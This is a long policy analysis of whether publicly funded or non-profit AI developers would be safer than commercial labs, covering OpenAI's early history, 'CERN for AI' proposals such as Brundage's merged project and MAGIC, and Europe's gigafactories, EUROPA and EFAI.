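The best example of patience comes from February 2019, a month before OpenAI created its capped-profit company. OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, but withheld the full weights until November because it feared misuse. It had no product on sale, so it lost no revenue by waiting. Supporters of the argument would expect a public-interest developer to behave this way, although there is no evidence that the board had to insist on it. The delay may also have protected nobody, since Altman now calls the worry "misplaced".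 He credits the worry with leading OpenAI to release models in steps so that society can adapt, a practice that also suits a company with products to sell.

In a second example, Brockman and Sutskever refused Musk's terms in September 2017. They gave up their largest donor because they saw one person controlling AGI as a danger in itself. If they had wanted only money, they would have accepted. However, they were negotiating over a for-profit company at the time, and the letter shows how close they came to agreeing.

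However, the non-profit's board was in charge both when OpenAI took on investors in 2019 and when it removed the caps on their profits in 2025. Five of the eight directors in March 2019 were not employees, including Holden Karnofsky, who later led Anthropic's rewrite of its safety pledge. The board is not known to have used its power to cancel all equity. When the directors acted against the chief executive in 2023, the result was a new board.

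The pauses and the shelved model of 2026 came after the recapitalisation, so OpenAI's most expensive known delays date from its most commercial period. Its models were also far more dangerous by then. GPT-2 could write misleading text, while the agents of 2026 had broken into other companies' computers. Comparing the two periods cannot separate the effect of the company's structure from that of its models' danger.

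### Too little revenue or the wrong donors?

One reading of this history is that no developer can stay at the frontier without revenue. OpenAI defends itself with this argument, and the sums involved make it hard to dispute. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, more than 900 times what donors gave through 2021. United Way has raised $4.6 billion in a year, and at that rate a charity would need about 26 years to collect as much. Some of OpenAI's money pays for computers that serve hundreds of millions of users, which a pure research laboratory would not need, so the gap overstates what the research alone would cost. But research would have to be a very small share of the total for donors to be able to fund a frontier developer.

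In January 2018, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI was also losing people, almost entirely over pay. He added that wealthy people were willing to donate but far more willing to invest. Offering shares solved both problems, and in 2023 those shares gave employees a reason to resist the board. A government laboratory on civil-service salaries would have the same trouble recruiting, and would find it harder to offer shares.

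Another reading is that private donations were unreliable and that stable public funding would have lasted. Musk gave about a third of all donations, and he could end his support with a single email during a dispute over who would be in charge. A parliament can also withdraw funding, but more slowly, and it wouldn't ask to become chief executive, as Musk did. Brockman expected public money to come in eventually. His July 2017 plan had OpenAI as a non-profit until the end of that year, a for-profit from 2018 and a "Government project" at a date marked only with question marks.

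The order of events weakens this reading, because Musk, Brockman and Sutskever had agreed that the non-profit form might no longer be right two months before Musk stopped paying. Steadier donors would have spared OpenAI a winter short of money, but they would not have changed its view that it needed billions of dollars a year. Only a far larger sponsor could have met that need, and in 2017 no government was offering to. Yoshua Bengio, who advised OpenAI at its founding, still chose the non-profit form when he set up LawZero, an AI safety laboratory, in 2025.

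Altman did look for public money. In *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, Kanchwala (2026) relays a report that Altman told US officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that intelligence agencies found no evidence of one. An official called the claim a "sales pitch". If the report is right, Altman's case for public funding was that America had to win a race. A government that had paid billions for that reason would have been unlikely to support delays for safety.

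## The proposals for a "CERN for AI"

OpenAI's founders wanted more money than donors would give, and in 2017 no government was offering to make up the difference. People who propose a "CERN for AI" want governments to fund AI development jointly. Twelve European countries founded CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 to do research on a scale that Chatham House, a London think tank, describes as "beyond the means of any single country".

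According to GCSP, a security-policy centre in Geneva, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first publicly proposed a "CERN for AI" at a summit there in 2017. The label has since been applied to institutions that have little in common. The Simon Institute, another Geneva think tank, counted 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that used it. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) even applies it to ICAIN, a decentralised network whose partners share computing power, data and talent.

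RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) sorts the proposals into five concepts and reports no consistent opinion on the "form, function, or purpose" of such a body. On the question of whether a developer without revenue pressure would be safer, the proposals differ mainly in whether they would merge the leading laboratories, build a new one to compete with them, or set up a research centre that builds no frontier models.

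Supporters also give different reasons why their institution would be safer. It might have no profit motive, be far enough ahead of everyone else to stop development, bring together experts who now work for rivals, or give outsiders the power to halt it. Of these, only the lack of a profit motive requires a public-interest developer. A company can have a long lead, rival companies can share their safety experts, and a regulator can halt a private laboratory.

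### One merged project

Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI and left partly to change his own incentives. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he proposes that companies and countries pool their resources in a single civilian project, which would start small and grow into the world's leading AI developer.

Brundage sums up the plan as "5-4-5". The members first make their chips and data centres secure enough to reach level 5, the top of RAND's scale for protecting model weights. They then work out how to reach level 4, the top of a scale for AI safety. Next, they pool their computing power, engineers and secret methods to reach level 5 on a scale of AI capabilities, which would take AI well beyond human abilities. Finally, they spread the benefits, mostly through weaker versions of the models. Brundage expects the steps to overlap, but he wants as much security and safety work as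 possible done early, because reckless groups would probably steal whatever an insecure project built.

The security step needs governments, and its top level probably requires help from national-security agencies, which gives a state-backed project a clear advantage over a company. Chipmakers could make chips that are harder to hack, but no AI company has enough bargaining power to insist on it while chips are scarce. The biggest AI data centres are insecure, and the secure ones that governments own are probably much smaller. Brundage suggests that the US National Security Agency could regularly test the project's defences by attacking them. He would consider the step successful when nobody could take the weights out without "a highly visible series of decisions with many people involved".

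In the safety step, experts from each company would try to break the other companies' models. Outside scientists, who now mostly study open models that lag behind the frontier, could examine the most capable models on site or through special interfaces. The companies would merge their safety policies into one. Governments and the public would help decide how much risk to accept, for example whether reaching the next level of capability justifies a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe.

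Brundage objects on principle to letting profit-driven companies build the most dangerous AI, and equally to letting governments build it in pursuit of their own national interests. The practical benefits he expects come from merging projects rather than from removing those motives. Scattered experts would work on the same systems, and a project far ahead of the rest could take its time. In the race model, replacing a commercial rival with a cautious developer gives the leader more room for safety, and a merger does the same on a large scale.

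Brundage's plan doesn't clearly remove revenue pressure. He leaves open how members would sell what the project makes, and he lists new revenue as one reason for companies to join. A member waiting for a product from the project would have the usual commercial reasons to want it soon.

The sequence of security first, then safety, then capability applies only to the members' joint work. Brundage doesn't assume that companies will pause their own research in the meantime, so they could keep racing each other during the project's early years. The pressure to race would ease only once the project overtook its members in capability.

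Brundage would get there in small steps. One company commits 1% of its computing power, another matches it, the first raises its share to 3%, and so on. To estimate how large the shares would need to be, suppose that five companies have equal computing power and each gives the same share, x. If one company's total counts as 1, the joint project has 5x and each company keeps 1 − x. The project has as much as each company keeps when 5x = 1 − x, so x is about 17%. To have twice as much, it needs about 29% from each.

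The project could therefore take the lead while every company kept most of its computers for its own business. But if each company contributed 3%, the project would have only 15% of one company's computing power, and no member would have given up much. The hard decisions come later, when each company has to trust that the others will keep contributing. Brundage proposes pledges that bind only once enough others have signed. Anthropic would accept a longer delay if its rivals also waited than if it waited alone, which suggests that such pledges could attract companies.

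If the safety problems turned out to be harder than expected, the merged project could slow down. How long it could afford to would depend on who was still outside it and how capable they were. Brundage accepts this limit and thinks his plan would improve the odds but would not be enough by itself.

*We can prevent AI disaster* proposes the Multilateral AGI Consortium (MAGIC), an international body that would run the world's only advanced AI facility. Governments would make it illegal for anyone else to carry out high-risk AI development independently. MAGIC would have a safety mandate and no private owners, but most of its safety gain would come from the ban on other developers. If the ban held, no rival could release a system that MAGIC was holding back, so its delays would delay the technology itself. MAGIC would be just one more cautious developer in a race if others evaded the ban, and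 it could not see its competitors.

Ian Hogarth, who chaired the UK's AI Safety Institute, proposed a similar "Island model". Lawfare describes it as a joint international laboratory that would study superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, in a highly secure facility.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would wait until AGI was close before bringing people together. New Savanna (2026) quotes him saying that the world's best minds should "do the final steps in a very rigorous scientific way", with philosophers, economists and social scientists involved. He also said he would support a pause if his competitors did, which the commentary around the quotation calls easy to say. A merger at the last moment would come when the potential gains looked largest and each company had the most to lose by sharing. Companies would find it easier to make concessions in an early merger,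 but its supporters would have to persuade people who don't yet see the danger.

Any shared project also needs rules on who can stop it. Sastry and colleagues see it as an advantage that one worried member country could bring about a halt. Brundage worries that a member with a secret AI project could vote for delay in order to catch up. Making the project easier to stop protects against recklessness but also makes sabotage easier. Brundage suggests giving some decisions to randomly chosen people, who would have no stake in a rival project.

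He also concedes that the project could become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy. To prevent this, he proposes leaving to companies whatever they do better, such as designing chips, avoiding voting rules that limit every decision to what the most reluctant member will accept, and agreeing in advance how to close the project if it fails. A closure plan is unusual for a public body, and it would probably be the hardest of these remedies to carry out, because by then the body would have staff and allies who wanted it to survive.

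### A new laboratory that competes with the companies

European politicians mostly have a different kind of project in mind. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has called for a CERN for AI that would pool Europe's own resources. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has drawn up a plan. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), in *Building CERN for AI*, estimate the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. The Centre for Future Generations' *EU needs a CERN moment* compares this sum to a third of the budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research fund.

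The laboratory would have two tracks. Programme directors on the first would fund teams at universities and companies, following the model of ARPA, the American defence research agency whose projects led to the internet. The laboratory's own staff would work together on the second, under tighter security. The directors would back ambitious, risky programmes, and the results should justify the whole effort even if only about a tenth of them succeeded.

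At least 25% of the money for computing and staff would go to foundational research, such as understanding what happens inside a model or designing systems with mathematical limits on their behaviour. If the rule applied to the whole budget, this would come to at least €7.5 billion over three years. Petropoulos and colleagues think that without a fixed share, resources would drift towards "quick wins and immediate applications". They are admitting that a public laboratory would also face pressure to move away from safety. The fixed share is a sensible defence because spending is easier to check than intentions.

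The pull would be strong because Petropoulos and colleagues also require the laboratory to improve Europe's economic competitiveness and security "from day one", while the ability to push the most advanced AI further in a responsible way can come later. The same think tank, the International Centre for Future Generations, says in an earlier article, *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, that the project could win the EU a market share worth trillions of euros. A laboratory that governments fund to win market share faces revenue pressure, even if no shareholder is asking for a dividend.

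Its funding would add to that pressure. The EU, member countries and private partners would make the core contributions, and the laboratory would also earn money from industry, licences and renting out computing power. The original CERN has a long-term budget secured by an international treaty, and it takes only public money so that private interests cannot influence its decisions. CAIRNE, a European confederation of AI laboratories, lists both features among the reasons for CERN's success, according to Science Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*. The argument for public-interest developers depends on both features, and the Brussels plan gives up at least the public-only funding.

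A board representing the member countries would hold most of the power over the laboratory. Two boards of independent experts would check the laboratory's work, one monitoring whether it kept to its mission and the other dealing with scaling up and deploying models. Petropoulos and colleagues describe the expert boards as giving guidance and leave ultimate control with the member countries, so governments would have the final say if the experts wanted to halt a project and its directors did not.

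Those governments would have told voters that the laboratory was Europe's answer to falling behind. There could be 33 of them, since the plan includes the 30 countries of the European Economic Area and invites the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Any one of them could treat a warning from the experts as another government's responsibility. Petropoulos and colleagues want the expert boards to give their feedback publicly, which would at least make it embarrassing to ignore them.

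The laboratory's proposed three-year budget was large by the standards of early 2025. Petropoulos and colleagues note that €400 million, the most the EU would then spend on computing for one of its AI Factories, could buy and connect about 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. At that price, half of €30 billion would buy about 190,000, at a time when OpenAI was building clusters of more than 100,000 chips. But Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure that year, and in March 2026 OpenAI raised roughly three times the laboratory's entire budget.

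Petropoulos and colleagues replied to such comparisons by pointing to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had caught up with far fewer resources. They expected new training methods to reward good ideas as well as big budgets. In a comment on Silicon Continent, a blog about Europe's economy, a person who had co-written a paper on a CERN for AI cites a US government evaluation from May 2026 and says that Chinese open models are falling further behind the frontier. The commenter has "definitely moved away" from the idea of a publicly funded effort to compete at the frontier. One comment from someone who doesn't name the paper is weak evidence of what supporters think, but the evaluation it cites directly undercuts the DeepSeek argument.

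A wider group of countries might be able to afford more. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Paris Peace Forum, 2025) proposes that "AI bridge powers", which are middle-sized economies, share chips, talent and data to build competitive frontier models. Its argument starts from sovereignty. The US controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%, so other countries must either depend on foreign systems or fall behind. If the purpose is independence, any delay for safety also delays that independence.

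RAND's researchers judge the value of each concept with Porter's five forces, a business-school framework for assessing how hard it is to profit in a market, given the strength of existing rivals, new entrants, substitutes, suppliers and buyers. Applied to a new public laboratory, the framework shows which pressures public money would remove. Buyers who can switch to a cheaper model threaten only a developer that needs sales. Powerful suppliers affect every developer, since a public laboratory has to buy chips from the same few companies as OpenAI does. A plan that relies on licence income, like the one from Brussels, would face both pressures.

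A laboratory that stays behind the frontier could still make useful discoveries about safety, which companies could then adopt. It would also give European regulators experts who had built large models themselves. But those benefits come from its research, so it could provide them without training a competing model. Training one could also do harm by adding another competitor to the AI race.

### A centre for safety research

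A CERN for AI that builds no frontier models would avoid that danger. It might bring researchers and engineers together in an international AI safety project, with large amounts of computing power and access to study the companies' most advanced models. They would publish methods for preventing accidents and misuse, which any developer could use. Chatham House raises the possibility of a similar body where countries could cooperate without the usual politics. Frazier's *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* criticises a US Senate plan because it supports innovation but neglects research into AI's risks.

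The safety gain from a "CERN for AI" would come entirely from pooled expertise. The centre would have no releases to delay, so the argument that developers without revenue pressure could wait longer before a release doesn't apply to it. Its researchers could report bad results about a technique without hurting their employer's sales, but the centre couldn't make developers act on them.

The centre would also depend on AI companies for staff and for models to study. Many of the best safety researchers work at frontier laboratories, and recruiting them could leave those laboratories less careful. Letting researchers keep both jobs would reduce the loss. Companies might refuse to share their best models for fear of theft, though the secure data centres and on-site research that Brundage proposes would ease this problem. Some of the centre's findings would also make AI more capable, as safety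 work often does. Whether the centre made the world safer would depend on which of its findings companies chose to use.

A safety centre would be far cheaper than the other designs, and countries that distrust each other could join without giving up control of their own AI. This makes it easier to set up than a merger, but it also means that the race between the companies would continue.

### Should an inspection agency come first?

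Some campaigners for binding limits on AI consider a "CERN for AI" a distraction. They accept that merging the leading companies and pausing development would make the world safer, but they don't expect the companies' chief executives to agree. They think a laboratory that tries to catch up with those companies is more likely, because European politicians want one for economic reasons, but that it would stay two or three generations of models behind and do little for safety. In their view, research matters less now than the will and the means to enforce limits. They want governments to agree on red lines that no developer may cross, and then to set up an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

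Petropoulos and colleagues would dispute the claim about research. They call making advanced AI safe and reliable "uncharted scientific territory" and cite OpenAI's admission that current safety techniques would not scale to much more powerful systems. If they are right, inspectors could find that a developer had crossed a red line when nobody knew how to make the system safe. The red line would then work as a ban with no clear end. That might still be better than continuing development, but governments would find it harder to maintain than a short pause.

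The nuclear precedent also fits the campaigners' preferred order poorly, because the institution came before the main red line. The IAEA began work in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave the agency much wider inspection duties, opened for signature only in 1968.

Brundage argues in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that inspections are useful but insufficient. An IAEA for AI would know where the biggest data centres were and could send inspectors to check their chips. He uses the conflict over Iran's nuclear programme to show that a country can allow inspections and still end up at the centre of an international crisis. Lawfare examines how the IAEA and the agency that polices the ban on chemical weapons responded to Iran, Syria and Russia, and concludes that designers of an AI agency must plan for the same difficulties.

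These are good reasons to doubt that an agency would be enough, but weak reasons to build a CERN for AI first. MAGIC's monopoly would depend entirely on finding illegal AI projects, and the leaders of Brundage's merged project would need to know how close outsiders were before deciding how long to wait. Both designs need something like an inspection agency to deliver their main benefit. Such an agency's rules would also apply to every developer, so it would do more for safety than changing who funds one of them.

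Some proposals combine joint AI development with international oversight. According to the Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI*, Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, wants an international agency to verify how countries use large amounts of computing power. Countries that refused to join could not import enough chips to build up that much power themselves. Alongside the agency, a CERN for AI would train frontier models in one place. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds national laws and a treaty, and replaces the global laboratory with a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. It defines frontier training runs as those larger than any so far, which it puts at 10²⁶ computing operations. Inspectors can count operations far more easily than they can judge how dangerous a model is. The package could take "years or decades"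 to build, and frontier models could advance a great deal in that time if they keep improving at their recent speed.

The first step of Brundage's plan could serve either approach. Chips that report their location, or carry identity numbers that nobody can alter, would help a joint project protect its data centres and help inspectors find hidden ones. Governments could pay for those chips now, before deciding whether to pursue a merger.

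### Who would control a single project?

A merger would leave one organisation in charge of the most powerful AI. Today, employees who think a company is reckless can move to a rival, customers can switch to another company, and companies look for flaws in each other's models. A single project would end most of that. If a group gained control of it, whether by theft, by political appointment or from inside, no rival would have equal power.

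Brundage sees this as the way his plan could make things "much worse". He proposes separating where the AI is located from who makes decisions about it. He points out that electricity companies are often monopolies, but governments still require them to serve everyone. CERN concentrates its equipment while many countries share the decisions. He would require agreement from a wide range of people for the most serious decisions, protect whistleblowers, and have a way to remove leaders who abuse their position.

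OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman but could not make the dismissal last, which gives a reason to doubt such formal powers. In a merged project, the strongest party would be the government of the country where the computers were located. Brundage would like the US to lead from the start, and sees no way to make the project secure without close government involvement. Other members could then have votes but no way to enforce them if the US government decided to use the AI for its own purposes. Brundage allows for spreading the data centres across several countries, which would help, but each extra site is another place for thieves to attack.

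The project could also make the race between countries worse. It would end the race among its members, but governments outside would see their rivals combining forces to build the most powerful technology in the world. China would have an obvious reason to respond with a merger of its own. Brundage expects progress to accelerate in the third step, once members combine their chips and methods, which would make it harder for outsiders to keep up. In the race model, a merger that doubled the leader's advantage but more than doubled its rival's enmity would leave less room for caution.

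Brundage's main defence is that the project would publish most of what it does, apart from the weights and some methods, because secrecy would make it look like an attempt to win. He hopes China would join after a successful first step, since both sides want to avoid a catastrophe. If China stayed out, members would keep using surveillance and espionage to watch its progress.

He admits that this part of the plan is unfinished, and compares it to the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected. He sees two reasons for hope. AI began in private companies rather than in a military programme, and its supply chain has choke points that nuclear weapons lack, such as the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of a machine needed to produce advanced chips. But members could use these choke points to shut countries out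 as well as to bring them in, and a government that expects to be shut out has a strong reason to build its own project quickly.

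## Europe's publicly backed laboratories

Since Ursula von der Leyen called for a "CERN for AI", European governments have backed three very different projects. The gigafactories are large data centres that will rent out computing power. EUROPA, a consortium under an Italian company, is to train an open model on public supercomputers. The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which seven countries launched in Paris on 2 December 2026, will be a non-profit research laboratory. EFAI comes closest to a public-interest developer, but it won't start work until 2027, so for now it can be judged only by its plans and funding.

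### Gigafactories under the CERN name

Von der Leyen launched InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion of investment in European AI, at a summit in Paris in February 2025. It included a €20 billion fund for four gigafactories with about 100,000 AI chips each, enough to train some of the world's most complex models. According to RCR Wireless' *Inside InvestAI* (2025), the Commission describes the gigafactories as a "CERN for AI", meaning a public-private partnership open to researchers, companies and governments.

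Two AI researchers, Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, complained that the Commission had borrowed the CERN name. The complaint is fair, because CERN runs its own machines for a shared scientific programme with public money secured by treaty, while a gigafactory would have tenants, each with its own plans. InvestAI also mixes public and private capital, and uses the EU's share to reduce the risk for the other investors, who will want a return. The operator of a gigafactory therefore needs customers, who will decide when their own models are ready for release, so this design does not remove revenue pressure from AI development.

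The gigafactories have also been slow to arrive. The Commission first asked who might want to build one and received 76 replies, covering 60 sites in 16 countries, according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules*. It opened the bidding on 30 July 2026, almost 18 months after the summit, and by then the plan had grown to as many as seven sites. The EU and national governments would contribute up to €10 billion and private investors at least €20 billion, according to Avcioglu's *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). Bids closed on 12 November. The Commission expects to choose the winners in early 2027, and each site should open within 18 months of signing its contract, so the first may not run until 2028.

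Much of the public money was still uncertain when the bidding opened. The Commission had set aside €1 billion and hoped for another €4 billion from the EU's next long-term budget, which governments were still negotiating, according to Antena 3's *UE a lansat finanțarea de 30 de miliarde de euro*, which relays reporting by Politico. National governments would have to provide the rest. The four smaller sites would have between 25,000 and 75,000 chips each and the three larger ones between 40,000 and 100,000 each, for a total of 220,000 to 600,000, compared with 400,000 in the original plan.

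Members of the European Parliament and industry representatives have asked whether AI companies will want that much computing power. A senior Commission official replied that demand already fills the existing facilities. If demand for the gigafactories is low, a non-profit laboratory might get cheap computing time in an underused one. If demand is high, the laboratory would have to queue with paying customers unless governments reserved capacity for it.

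### An open model from EUROPA

The European Commission launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge in February 2026 with EuroHPC, the body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers. The Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) describes a call for a model with a capacity equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The model should outperform "state-of-the-art systems on a range of relevant tasks". The winner would get up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for one year, about what the whole network can do in nine days.

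The EUROPA consortium, led by the Italian company Domyn, won on 19 June 2026. It will build an openly available model covering all 24 official EU languages. The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, as saying the project will show that Europe can "match the best while staying true to our values".

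Domyn has no guarantee of public money beyond this project, and the prize it won is a year of computing time. If the consortium stopped training for two months to investigate a warning, it could lose a sixth of that time, unless EuroHPC let it make up the hours later. The consortium also has to build a model that beats the best existing ones within the year. A company under investor pressure might well have more room for delay.

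EUROPA's promise to release its model openly causes a different problem. The promise helped it win public support, so it could not easily hold back the weights the way OpenAI did for a time with GPT-2. Nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them. Openness also has safety benefits, since outside researchers can examine the model without asking permission. But EUROPA made the promise before anyone could know what the model would be able to do. An open release would add little danger if the model ends up well behind the frontier, but if it reaches the level the Commission wants, everyone, including criminals, could get a copy of one of the most capable models in the world.

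The Commission does not mention safety tests, conditions for release or anyone who could stop the project in either announcement. It comes closest in the February call, where it hopes the challenge will help to build a "trustworthy and human-centric AI ecosystem". Both announcements are short, and the detailed rules of the competition may go further. EUROPA will have to obey the AI Act, the EU law that regulates AI systems by their level of risk, but so will any company that sells models in Europe.

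### How EFAI would work

The founders of EFAI are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, with support from the European Commission. The French president's office says in *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026) that EFAI will take on research that is too long-term for private venture capital and needs too much computing power and engineering for university laboratories.

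EFAI intends to look beyond large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. According to Libnanews, the laboratory plans to work on models of the physical world, learning methods, simulation and tools that could speed up scientific research. A model of the physical world might predict how a scene will change after someone acts in it. These are broad directions, and the laboratory's future managers will choose the actual programmes.

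The states are setting up a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form that lets EU countries run digital projects together. The consortium would pool public computing capacity and be the laboratory's shareholder. The laboratory would be a non-profit European company that hires researchers, selects projects and divides the computing time among them. Each country must complete its national procedures before it can take part, and other countries may join later.

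An advisory committee of scientists and entrepreneurs will help choose the laboratory's leaders, its first research subjects and the rules for sharing out public computing time. Its members include Bernhard Schölkopf, a director at the Max Planck network of institutes in Germany, and Menna El-Assady of ETH Zurich. The members do not represent their employers. The founders plan to start operations and name more contributors in the second quarter of 2027.

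The Élysée puts the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners have pledged about €800 million of support over five years. They include the American chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of the German retail group Schwarz. Part of this support is computing time and help from engineers rather than cash. Libnanews points out that the founders have not published each partner's share or how much money the laboratory will receive. Governments would own EFAI, but companies appear to account for most of the announced sum.

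The seven states would contribute up to 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years. A GPU-hour is one AI processor running for one hour. The Élysée says the countries are planning this, while Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* reports that they are still analysing whether they can provide it.

### How far the computing power would go

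EFAI's public allowance of 100 million GPU-hours a year would keep about 11,400 processors running all year. OpenAI was already building clusters of more than 100,000 chips in early 2025, so a commercial cluster of 200,000 is a reasonable comparison. Running nonstop, it would use up EFAI's allowance for one year in about three weeks, and for all five years in about 104 days.

| | Processors running all year | GPU-hours a year |
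|---|---|---|
| EFAI's public allowance (under study) | about 11,400 | 100 million |
| Smallest planned gigafactory | 25,000 | 219 million |
| Largest planned gigafactory | 100,000 | 876 million |
| Large commercial cluster | 200,000 | 1.75 billion |

The comparison is rough because companies use many of their processors to serve customers rather than for research, and because EFAI's partners will also bring computing time. If the partners gave their entire €800 million as computing time, at an assumed price of €2 per GPU-hour, EFAI would have about 20,500 processors, a tenth of the commercial cluster.

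EFAI's position could be worse, depending on the age and location of the processors it uses. An old processor does less computing in an hour than a new one, and the largest experiments need thousands of processors working together in one place. The founders have not announced which sites will provide the hours. If the hours are spread over supercomputers in seven countries, 11,400 processors would suit many medium-sized experiments better than one big one.

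The allowance is still generous by the standards of public research. It is several times the computing time used for Apertus, a public model from Switzerland. It is also more than twice the 5,000 processors that OpenAI hoped to have as a non-profit, and today's processors are much faster. But OpenAI soon decided it needed far more.

EFAI would start with roughly €200 million a year. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank whose blueprint for a CERN for AI the EU has not adopted, wanted at least €10 billion a year, 50 times as much. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* relies on estimates by the research group Epoch AI that only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models from 2027. It also puts the cost of developing these models at 3.5 times more each year. At that rate, if a frontier model cost $1 billion in 2027, one would cost more than $12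 billion in 2029. EFAI's entire first-phase budget would pay for about one such model in 2027, or a small part of one in 2029.

The objection that public developers are underfunded therefore applies to EFAI if it aims to compete with OpenAI or Anthropic at what they already do. Its founders could answer that it has a different aim. A laboratory that works on neglected methods can lead in those methods with far less equipment. If models of the physical world turned out to be a faster route to powerful AI, EFAI might for a while have a large enough lead to be cautious without falling behind.

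But that lead could be short. EFAI has promised open science, so a company with 200,000 processors could read about a promising method and scale it up long before EFAI did. To stop others from rushing a dangerous method into use, a small laboratory would have to keep it secret, and governments did not set up EFAI to do that.

### Safety and sovereignty as stated aims

Élysée introduces EFAI by calling AI a foundation of Europe's industrial competitiveness, scientific leadership and democratic resilience. To strengthen its "technological sovereignty", it says, Europe must keep supporting its existing companies and also launch EFAI. It says the laboratory is meant to keep AI talent in Europe, make breakthroughs and give rise to start-ups.

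Other accounts of the launch have the same emphasis. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes the aim as reducing Europe's reliance on American and Chinese providers. Super Express quotes Dariusz Standerski, Poland's deputy minister for digital affairs, who wants the next AI breakthroughs to be made in Europe as well as used there.

Safety isn't among these aims. Libnanews describes each of EFAI's bodies but mentions no safety tests, no share of the budget for safety research and nobody with the power to stop a project. It reports that the founders have not yet decided on what terms the laboratory will publish its results, its models or their weights.

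Governments rarely include safety procedures when they announce a new institute, and the consortium and the laboratory do not legally exist yet, so their statutes could still cover all of this. But announcements show what governments expect voters and investors to care about. EFAI has announced nothing like the fixed share for foundational research in CFG's blueprint.

On 9 November, about three weeks before the launch of EFAI, the French government announced that states, AI developers and researchers had committed to concrete action on the safety of the most advanced models, according to the Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026). France seems to treat safety as a matter to agree on with existing frontier developers, and EFAI as a matter of industrial and research policy. This makes some sense because EFAI has no models yet, but a laboratory is easiest to make careful before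 it has staff, projects and a record to defend.

Sovereignty could also support safety. Von der Leyen said at the launch event that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year. Governments cannot examine frontier models they have no access to, and a European laboratory would give regulators people who know how such systems work. But if EFAI found a risk in something it had built, the goal of catching up would discourage a delay, and the founders have announced no aim that would favour one.

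The laboratory's own director would most likely decide whether to go ahead, because the laboratory chooses the projects. The consortium, as shareholder, could presumably replace the management, but seven governments would first have to agree on a response. A single state could withhold its own computing time, which might slow a project without ending it. The advisory committee can influence who gets the top job but, as Libnanews describes its role, has no veto afterwards. Private partners could delay their contributions, though they have little reason to do so for the sake of public safety, and worried outsiders could only turn to the law.

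### Can EFAI escape "release or perish"?

CFG argued for a Franco-German plan to create a public-private non-profit laboratory, which was due to start in early 2026. EFAI has the same basic design and may or may not be formally the same project. CFG argues that this structure shields researchers from the commercial pressure to "release or perish" and from similar pressure created by rivalry between the United States and China, so that they can be patient and put new ideas ahead of capabilities that would be useful in the near term.

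CFG is probably right about the stage of research when there is nothing to sell. EFAI will have no subscribers to lose if its next model is late and no shares that could fall in value. Its funding promises run for five years, longer than EUROPA's grant, and investors expect no quick return from the subjects it will study. A researcher who finds after two years that a method doesn't work, or isn't safe, can publish that result without hurting the employer's sales.

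EFAI's private partners have businesses that it could help. Schwarz Digits is also competing for a gigafactory, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories* (2026), and being a founder of EFAI may help it present itself as a pillar of European AI. AMD sells chips and has signed a letter of intent with the Commission about hardware for the gigafactories. It would benefit if leading European researchers wrote their software for its processors. Neither company needs EFAI to release a dangerous model, but both would gain from visible success. Their support is due to end after five years, which gives the laboratory's managers a deadline for showing results. This arrangement is less risky than OpenAI's early dependence on Elon Musk.

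Politicians also added pressure. At the summit where the seven countries launched EFAI, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that Europeans had no choice but to accelerate, and that he was convinced they could win the race and wanted to, as Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026) reports. He was speaking about Europe as a whole rather than EFAI in particular, after eight large companies, including Airbus, Siemens and the French AI developer Mistral, had promised joint projects. The French presidency estimated that those projects could add up to €150 billion a year to Europe's economy by 2030–35. A laboratory launched at such a summit is unlikely to have sponsors who are indifferent to how fast it moves. Macron's remarks are also hard to reconcile with CFG's claim that such a body escapes the pressure of rivalry with the United States and China,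 because he gave that rivalry as the reason for urgency.

In the same article, CFG calls urgent action "the only way to not miss the boat" and warns that entering frontier development will soon be prohibitively expensive unless the EU earns money from AI and reinvests it immediately. It also wants governance that avoids consensus and delivers quickly. These are sensible aims for a body that might otherwise spend years in committee, but the resulting laboratory would have to justify any pause to impatient backers. If the EU has to earn money from AI to pay for more AI, a publicly funded laboratory would still face revenue pressure through the public budget.

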